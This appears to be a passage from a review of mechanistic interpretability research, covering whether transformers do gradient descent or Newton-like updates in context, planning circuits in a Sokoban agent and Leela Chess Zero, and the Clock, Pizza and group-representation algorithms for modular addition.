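Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results of the calculation. Gradient descent and exact methods are both likely to compute the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ and later the weight vector. The group trained probes to read these two quantities from the activations of a 16-layer model, on problems with four inputs.

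The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, in the expected order. As a control, the group trained a transformer on problems where w never changed, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes on that model did significantly worse at recovering the sum.

The probes worked well only when they were small neural networks, whereas the group's constructions store both quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. The group ran no causal interventions to check whether the model uses these quantities. Finding the sum also doesn't help distinguish between algorithms, because gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all need it.

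### The second-order rival

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that deep transformers behave like iterative Newton rather than gradient descent. Iterative Newton is a second-order method, which corrects for curvature as well as following the slope.

The worked example shows the difference. The exact solution divides Σxy = 10 by S = Σx² = 5. Iterative Newton avoids the division by keeping an estimate m of 1/S and improving it:

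m ← 2m − m²S

The prediction for the query is 10m × 3. Starting from m = 0.1, which gives the same first prediction as one gradient step, the two methods continue as follows:

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Each gradient descent step halves the fraction of the error that remains, while each Newton iteration squares that fraction. From this kind of starting point, k Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps, in any number of dimensions. Every Newton prediction in the table is therefore also a gradient descent prediction from a later step. Since both methods also reach the same final answer, neither that answer nor any single set of predictions can distinguish them. The way to tell them apart is to measure how much progress the network makes from one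 layer to the next.

To measure this, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They fitted a new output layer to the activations at each depth to get a prediction. For each candidate method, they then looked for the number of steps at which its errors were most similar to the transformer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers corresponded to hundreds of additional steps.

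Their other test used inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, so that the largest curvature was 100 times the smallest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these problems, but the transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on the easier problems. The transformer had only 12 layers, so it can't have been taking one plain gradient step per layer.

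The evidence against plain gradient descent in these models is strong, but the evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker, because BFGS, another method that builds up an estimate of the curvature, fitted about as well. The group didn't claim that the models use Newton's method specifically. The new output layers are also a kind of probe, so they show that the answer gets easier to read with depth, but they don't necessarily show that each layer passes a finished guess to the next.

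The group also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. A 12-layer model could then run only four iterations, far fewer than 21, so the trained network must be doing something the proof doesn't describe. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction, which uses two layers of linear attention for each step of matrix inversion. It also extends second-order methods to logistic regression, where the labels are categories. These results add to the algorithms a transformer could be running but don't show which one it runs.

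The two accounts are closer than they first appeared. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved that GD++ can also converge at a second-order rate, because repeatedly transforming the inputs corrects for curvature. Fu and colleagues accepted this result in a note added to their paper and argued that it supported their own account. Plain gradient descent remains a good account of a single linear layer. In deeper models, both groups find some correction for curvature, and they disagree partly over whether to call the result gradient descent.

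Still, some disagreement remains. The proof shows that suitable settings for GD++ exist, but not that training finds them. The experiments also used different networks. The GD++ comparison came mainly from models with up to five layers of linear attention, while the Newton comparison came from a standard transformer with softmax.

### Predicting the next item in a sequence

In all these experiments, researchers trained the transformer to solve regression problems from examples. Language models, however, learn only to predict the next token (piece of text). In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language modeling by training transformers to predict the next observation in sequences of vectors. In the simplest case, a hidden matrix turned each observation into the next, and each sequence had a different matrix.

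A transformer could solve this by regression if it treated each observation as an input and the following one as its label. Both must be at the same position for attention to use them as a pair, but they arrive at different positions. The hypothesis therefore predicts that an early layer will copy the previous observation into the current position. Attention in the first layer did concentrate on the current and previous positions, and a linear probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from that layer's output. When the observations revealed only part of the hidden system, good predictions required a longer history, and the probe could recover several past observations.

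When the pairs were already supplied, a single layer of linear attention again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. For a model with six layers, the group found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200. The formula reproduced the model's behaviour with almost no loss, but the group considered it "difficult to interpret" as an optimization algorithm. Some of the distilled formulas for learned optimizers were also hard to interpret.

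The group instead used probes and a theoretical algorithm that improves the conditioning of the problem layer by layer before taking a gradient step. Activations in deeper layers contained better approximations of both the next observation and the reconditioned inputs. At every sequence length, the theoretical algorithm with k steps also had almost the same error as a transformer with k layers. The group had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformer, so the agreement is stronger evidence than if they had fitted it to the transformer. But the agreement is only in error, so a different algorithm with the same efficiency would also have matched.

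Standard transformers use softmax attention, while the theory assumes linear attention. To see whether this matters, the group replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to match its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, the loss hardly changed unless the replaced layer was the first. That exception fits the theory, in which the first layer needs softmax to do the copying.

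The proposed mechanism also explained why the error briefly rose before it fell when the group gave these sequence models ordinary regression examples, a pattern researchers had also seen in language models. A model that pairs every item with the next will correctly pair each input with its label, but it will also pair each label with the unrelated input that follows. Exact least squares applied to the same overlapping pairs showed the same early rise. Saying only that the models learn well would not explain this rise.

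Finally, the group built the hypothesis into a new kind of layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly in one go. A two-layer model with one softmax layer and one of these new layers performed best of all the models tested. This shows that least squares suits the task, but not whether ordinary transformers use gradient steps to approximate it.

### Does any of this apply to language models?

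Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that two claims had become mixed up. Experiments supported the claim that some transformer weights, set by hand or learned by training on regression, perform gradient descent. People were citing those experiments as evidence that language models trained on ordinary text do so too.

Some of their objections concern the setup:

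- **Training.** Language models don't train on prompts made up entirely of matching inputs and labels. The sequence experiments partly answer this, since those models only predicted the next observation, but the sequences came from simple artificial systems and not from text.
- **Sparse weights.** In the one-layer construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This objection is weak, because the construction isn't unique. Storing the same inputs and labels in rotated coordinates would give matrices with hardly any zeros and identical behaviour.
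- **The number of examples.** The factor η/N depends on how many examples the prompt contains, and the construction doesn't explain how a model would adjust it. Softmax attention might help here, since its scores sum to 1 however many examples there are.

The argument from order is more serious. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues put eight examples from a news classification task into ten different orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with optimizers that process examples one at a time.

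Part of this difference comes from the architecture. Each position in a language model can only use earlier ones, so the model can't use the second example when it processes the first. A layered version of gradient descent with this restriction depends on the order of the examples. If the second example in the worked problem were (2, 5), two such layers would predict 5.70 with the examples in one order and 5.64 in the other. So sensitivity to order doesn't rule out every algorithm based on gradients. But the effect in this example is only about 1%, and nobody has shown that it would be large enough in a language model to explain the difference.

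Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four text classification tasks, using up to eight examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The two methods raised the probabilities of different words, and they agreed less with each other than in-context learning did with itself when the examples changed order.

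This is good evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning of the whole model, which Dai and colleagues had proposed for language models. It is weaker evidence against the original hypothesis, in which gradient descent adjusts a small model held in the activations. To test that hypothesis, Shen and colleagues had to guess which part of LLaMA-7B might act as the small model, and they tried fine-tuning one set of matrices in a middle or deep layer. They acknowledge that they could not search all the possibilities, and conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

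The proponents had been fairly cautious themselves. In their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Two years later, Vladymyrov and colleagues still described the mechanism in large language models as a major open problem.

The question was apparently still open at the start of 2026. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent as one of several theoretical perspectives on in-context learning. Another is that transformers average over the hypotheses that fit the prompt. Both could be true, because gradient descent could be how the network computes that average. In noisy linear regression, for instance, ridge regression gives exactly the right average, and a network could approximate it with gradient steps.

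Work on the gradient account has moved beyond linear regression. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent". Kernel methods replace the dot product xᵢ·x_q with a more flexible measure of similarity between inputs, which brings the theory closer to softmax attention. This result doesn't by itself answer the objection from Shen and colleagues, which was about models trained on ordinary text.

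### What came over from earlier optimizers

This research made almost no use of the 2020 tools themselves. A search for fixed points needs a single update rule applied repeatedly, but most transformers have different weights in every layer. Some models do repeat the same layer, such as the two-layer one that matched GD++. A researcher could look for such a model's fixed points and linearize around them, and the eigenvalues would show how fast it converges in each direction.

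A version of the update function would be easier to carry over. A researcher could vary one label, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and plot the prediction. Single-layer linear attention must give a straight line with slope (η/N)(xᵢ·x_q). In a standard transformer, the curve might level off for extreme labels, which would be the counterpart of gradient clipping.

The vocabulary did carry over. As in 2020, researchers described an unknown algorithm by comparing it with known ones, so the answer depended on which ones they included. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* used least squares, nearest neighbours and averaging. Akyürek and colleagues added gradient descent and ridge regression, and Fu and colleagues added Newton's method and several related methods. Each time the list grew, a different algorithm became the best match for some of the models. The best match can also be a poor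 one, as it was for the one-layer models that matched a gradient step better than the other candidates, but still not closely.

The architecture also guarantees some findings. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that every layer of a linear transformer maintains a linear regression model, whatever data the transformer was trained on. Finding an implicit weight vector in such a network is therefore not evidence of what it learned. Similarly, linearizing a recurrent optimizer always produces something like momentum.

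The same group did find an algorithm that nobody had listed as a candidate. They trained linear transformers on regression problems in which the amount of noise varied from prompt to prompt, and analyzed the weights. The updates to the implicit model resembled gradient descent with momentum, but used matrices instead of single numbers as coefficients. The algorithm also rescaled every label by 1 + ωΣy², where ω is a learned number. When ω is negative, larger labels lead to smaller predictions. This makes sense because noise makes the labels larger on average, and the best response to noise is to shrink the estimate. With 20 examples and a noise variance of 5, the ideal factor is roughly 20/(20 + 5), or 0.8.

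Given the data's noise level, ridge regression shrinks its estimates in much the same way. Someone comparing only predictions might therefore have labelled this network "ridge regression" and missed how it estimates the noise.

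## Networks that plan in Sokoban and chess

A network that plans would have to consider several courses of action, work out where they lead and pick one, whereas a transformer that fits a regression in its prompt only has to adjust a few numbers. Researchers have analyzed the internals of two networks that may plan in some detail: a recurrent agent that solves Sokoban puzzles, and the transformer inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

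### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8×8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which may make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the agent has no built-in simulator of the game and learns only from rewards. The group did not build in any particular planning algorithm and relied on ordinary training to produce one.

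The DRC's state is a stack of grids, called channels, that match the board square for square. The network has three layers with 32 channels each. It updates every square in the same way using 3×3 grids of weights, called kernels, so each update moves information by only one square. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DRC's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that a trained agent also gets extra computation on its own by moving in cycles at the start of a level, and that training rewards this. These results suggest planning, but they don't show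 that the agent has a plan, because extra computation could help any network that is slow to settle on an output.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them to count as a planner. The group guessed that a DRC would store its plans square by square. For each square, they chose to look for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value is "never" if the agent won't make that move.

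Linear probes were trained to predict these labels for each square from the 32 numbers that a layer stores there. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. Most squares have the label "never", so the group scored the probes by macro F1, which gives all five labels equal weight. The probes far outperformed others trained on the raw board. Adding the numbers from the eight neighbouring squares barely improved them, so the plan for a square is stored at that square.

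The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the group held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of individual examples in which a plan ran into a problem and changed.

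To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the group built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the state along the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
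|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success with random weights varied widely between sets, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to block it. The probe weights still did much better in every layer.

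### From probes to weights

Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes in their 2024 study, and found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. For their 2025 paper, they inspected all 96 channels of the same DRC by hand and found that many already held the plan in readable form. A "box-right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. They called 59 of the channels path channels. The other 37 mostly hold the next move, the positions of objects, or nothing that the group could identify.

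Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%.

The group also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the box channels worked 86% of the time, compared with 83% for the earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53% and 21%. The group's explanation is that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. (Bush and colleagues' much higher rates for the agent's path come from a different test, on a different DRC, in which they kept up the intervention until the agent had taken the long route.)

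Because the channels have readable meanings, so do the kernels that connect them. They build a plan roughly like this:

1. **Start.** Kernels that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate a few path-channel squares next to them.
2. **Extend.** Other kernels copy this activation one square further along the channel's direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker kernels handle turns, so a route tends to continue straight while it can.
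3. **Stop and retreat.** Walls produce negative activation. The same extension kernels carry it back along the route, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative grow.
4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The group tested several of these steps by intervention. In one level, the network planned a route into a wall, then backtracked and found a way round. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a plan had faded next to a square with negative activation. The change prevented the fading in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but only 49% for those that store imminent ones. The group attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in those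 channels, such as the competition in step 4.

The account also explains why the agent prefers short routes, although nothing in the path channels seems to measure length. If two chains growing towards each other each add one square per update, they close a gap of 7 squares after about four updates and a gap of 13 after about seven, so the shorter route usually connects first and suppresses the other. To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

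A practical prediction came out of this as well. On boards much larger than the 10×10 ones used in training (8×8 inside the outer wall), plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the state by 1.2 let plans travel further, and the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, where it had previously failed above 15×15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop. (The main text credits 1.4 with solving a 40×40 level, while the appendix credits 1.2.)

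Four more DRCs, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

The group could not interpret 21 channels. It also doesn't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent or an obstacle slightly can change the chosen plan. The group only partly understands the channels it labelled. Predictions based on the objects on the board and the later moves had a correlation of 66% with the activity of the box channels and 51% with that of the agent channels. The group regards these figures as lower bounds because its test could not represent plans that the network had considered and rejected.

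### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations move by move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and studied the network that proposes moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares like a token. Leela's developers trained it to predict which moves the tree search would favour, so it learned from search results, whereas the DRC learned only from rewards.

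The group wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect the correct continuation to be represented in it. That left 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of these, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

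These studies count both players' moves, so the third move is the player's own follow-up after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move before choosing the first. The group looked for this representation on the square where the piece would land.

They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. The two runs used positions that differed by one small change, which greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller version. The researchers copied one square's activations at one layer and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55, enough to cut it from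 50% to 37%.

When the group patched all 360 attention heads one at a time, a head in layer 12, called L12H12, had by far the largest effect. It often carries this information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Deleting only the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

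Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would stand there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, which suggests the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do next.

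A probe given the first move's landing square identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% figure applies only to chess puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line.

### How far the look-ahead extends

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the squares where those moves land also affected the first move, although the probe had low accuracy for the seventh. L12H12 seemed to carry information back from these later moves too, so it responds to a pattern of moves rather than to a fixed number of moves ahead.

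Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves share a landing square and found the mechanism less general than the averages suggested. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in those that did not.

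On 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated their tests on puzzles that it gets wrong. They first used the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations to the network's output stage to see which move it would choose at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. With otherwise similar filters, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared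 with 23,601 solved ones.

The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved ones, and deleting the same connection in L12H12 still lowered the odds of the correct move. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. The later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and less to attack.

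The group then pushed the activations away from these preferences, using a direction computed from ordinary games, and recovered 72% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate, general set of puzzles, the same change let the network solve 62% of the forgotten puzzles and 34% of those that no layer had solved before. The change does more than restore lost solutions because it makes the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles. The much higher rate for forgotten puzzles supports the explanation but doesn't show how the late layers override the solution.

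Training did not favour these mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits. The late preferences probably work well in ordinary positions but fail in these rare ones. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour from a mechanism, since a researcher could describe the look-ahead correctly and still predict the wrong move.

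### What carried over between the two networks

The general approach carried over. In both games, researchers guessed that the network stores future moves on the squares involved, trained probes to find them, and intervened to check that they matter. Most of the specific tools had to change with the architecture:

| | Sokoban agent | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Where the plan develops | Over repeated ticks, with the same weights | Over 15 layers, each with its own weights |
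| How information travels | Through kernels, one square at a time | Through attention, between any two squares |
| What the probe reads | One square | A pair of squares |
| Main intervention | Add a chosen move | Replace or delete information about a move |

Leela always uses 15 layers, so there is no direct way to give it extra thinking time. The logit lens is a partial substitute, but it also needed adapting because Leela rescales its activations after every layer. Sandmann and colleagues kept the rescaling steps in the later layers and switched off the rest of those layers.

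The Sokoban interventions also give stronger evidence of what the information means. The researchers wrote a new plan into the Sokoban agent and it carried the plan out, whereas most of the chess interventions only disrupted the existing choice.

The two kinds of explanation also differ in scope. The account of the DRC's kernels applies at every square and every tick, because the weights are the same. For Leela, researchers know the roles of a few heads in some types of puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works.

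Fixed-point analysis, one of the main tools of 2020, would suit the DRC better than Leela. The method requires constant input, which holding the agent still provides. A finished plan should then be a fixed point, and two equally good routes should give two stable points, probably with a saddle between them. The kernel analysis found the competition between routes without using fixed-point analysis.

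### What the researchers already knew

All of this work depended on knowing the games. Bush and colleagues had to decide in advance what their probes should look for. If the DRC had stored each route as a single code instead of a set of arrows, those probes might have found very little. In chess, the researchers took the correct continuation from the puzzle collection and recognized the knight, bishop and rook heads by patterns they knew from the rules.

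Finding an important component took less knowledge than interpreting it. Patching each head in turn would have identified L12H12 even if nobody had known what its connections meant. Showing that it links a future move to the present one required knowing which squares those moves used.

Taufeeque and colleagues automated part of the labelling by checking how well each channel predicted the later movements of the agent or a box. On the network they had already labelled by hand, this method found the movement channels with an F1 score of 74%. It needs less guesswork because anyone can record what an agent later does, but it still needs a list of possible movements and a board on which to locate them.

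Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent agent that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Both games still use a grid and a small set of moves. The group says it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

In language models, which have no board, researchers can instead compare activations with the text the model produces later. Taufeeque and colleagues cite work that found signs of upcoming words in language models writing poetry, and note that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses lightweight interventions to look for hidden planning in language models.

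### Is this search?

Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to have both an internal search and an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC has both, and so shows that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They don't count transformers that fit regressions to data in their prompts as examples, because these transformers don't act.

They list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of where each action leads, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for the final choice. The path channels and extension kernels are good candidates for the first two. They suggest that the value function is the strength of activation in the path channels, which rises near targets, falls near obstacles, and determines which competing route the network takes.

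The experiment with two half-built routes makes this last part doubtful. The agent loses 0.1 in reward with each step, so a route six steps longer should be worth 0.6 less, but the network chose the longer route when both were equally close to completion. The group accepts that the activations don't capture length, and describes this as a harmless difference between the learned value and the training reward.

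An algorithm can search without measuring path length. Breadth-first search, a standard method, spreads outward evenly from the start and finds the shortest route because that route reaches the goal first, so it never has to compare lengths. But whether activation strength counts as an explicit objective depends on how explicit an objective has to be, which more measurements of the DRC won't settle. Bush and colleagues avoid this problem because their three conditions for planning don't include an explicit objective.

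The claims about Leela are more modest. Jenner and colleagues describe look-ahead along a single line of moves and reserve "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test. Cruz's experiments with two lines are a step towards such a test. Leela also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. So if Leela does search internally, its final choice can go against both the line it found and its own estimate of the result.

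## Modular addition: several explanations of one learned algorithm

Nobody has fully explained the Sokoban agent or Leela. When researchers disagree about such networks, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the unexplained parts or different ideas of what an explanation should do. The cause is easier to identify in small networks that do modular addition, because several groups have analyzed them almost completely. These networks don't optimize anything, but each runs an algorithm it learned in training, and the groups still disagree about what that algorithm is.

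Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 3 + 5 = 1. A network receives the two numbers to add, a and b, as symbols, and nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. It gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and its answer is the c with the highest logit.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

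### Numbers as angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns addition into rotation. For a modulus P and a frequency k, it does the following:

1. Place each number on a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/P, and store the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. Add the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

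For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the angles are 154° and 257°. They add up to 411°, or 51° after a full turn, which is the position of 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 still score 0.62. Other frequencies put the numbers around the circle in a different order, so adding their scores widens the gap:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
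| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The extra frequencies matter more modulo 113, because with only one frequency the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The group found these waves throughout the network. It replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. The five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the scores, and removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five cosines and sines halved the loss. Removing those ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

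So the network did better with everything outside the explanation removed. This is good evidence that the right answers come from what the explanation describes, but it also means the explanation omits something the original network does, even if that is only noise.

The explanation also helped show why grokking is so sudden, although it was not built to answer that question. The group tracked how much the network's performance on its training pairs depended on the five frequencies. That dependence grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

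### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and reported that some networks use a different one. They worked modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed at a constant value. Fixed attention can add the points for a and b, but it can't multiply their coordinates, which the Clock requires.

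In the Pizza algorithm, the network uses the midpoint between the two points. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 206°, at a distance of 0.62 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 411°, which is equivalent to 51°, the position of 1. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, at either 26° or 206°, and doubling either angle gives the same position. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices of the circle.

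Hidden neurons can roughly double an angle without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. The trained network used a more elaborate version of this approximation.

A midpoint near the centre gives a weak signal, so Pizza scores carry an extra factor. Modulo 7 at frequency 1 they are

|cos(π(a − b)/7)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)

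The Clock gives the answer 1 the same score for every pair that adds up to 1, but the Pizza does not:

| Sum | Pizza score for 1 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

One of the two measurements Zhong and colleagues used to tell the algorithms apart was gradient symmetricity, which compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a (its vector inside the network) and in the embedding of b. The responses are identical if the network only adds the embeddings, but if it multiplies them, the response to a depends on b. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the standard one.

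Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, because a − b largely determines the score there. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the standard one scored 0.85.

The group also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The network with fixed attention then got only 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. On each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

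The Clock and Pizza formulas are so similar that the Clock should account for about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza network. A figure of 75% is therefore not good evidence that the Clock describes this network.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks changed from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks changed at a higher share. Some networks may use one algorithm for some frequencies and the other for the rest.

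The dispute over Clock and Pizza concerns a minority of the networks the group trained. Both algorithms need numbers arranged in circles, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the group's criterion for that, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The other networks arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the group left them for later study.

### Networks that combine permutations

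Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, in which every element can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. To combine elements a and b, it scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, then adding up the diagonal of the result. This total is largest when c is the right answer.

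For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), twice the Clock score. In the network for rearranging five objects, two sets of matrices, one of 4×4 matrices and one of single numbers, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The network's embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which is the rank needed to represent the 16 entries of a 4×4 matrix and the single number.

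Networks trained with different random seeds or designs learned different sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak universality", meaning that the networks share a general method, but examining one doesn't reveal which version of the method another will use.

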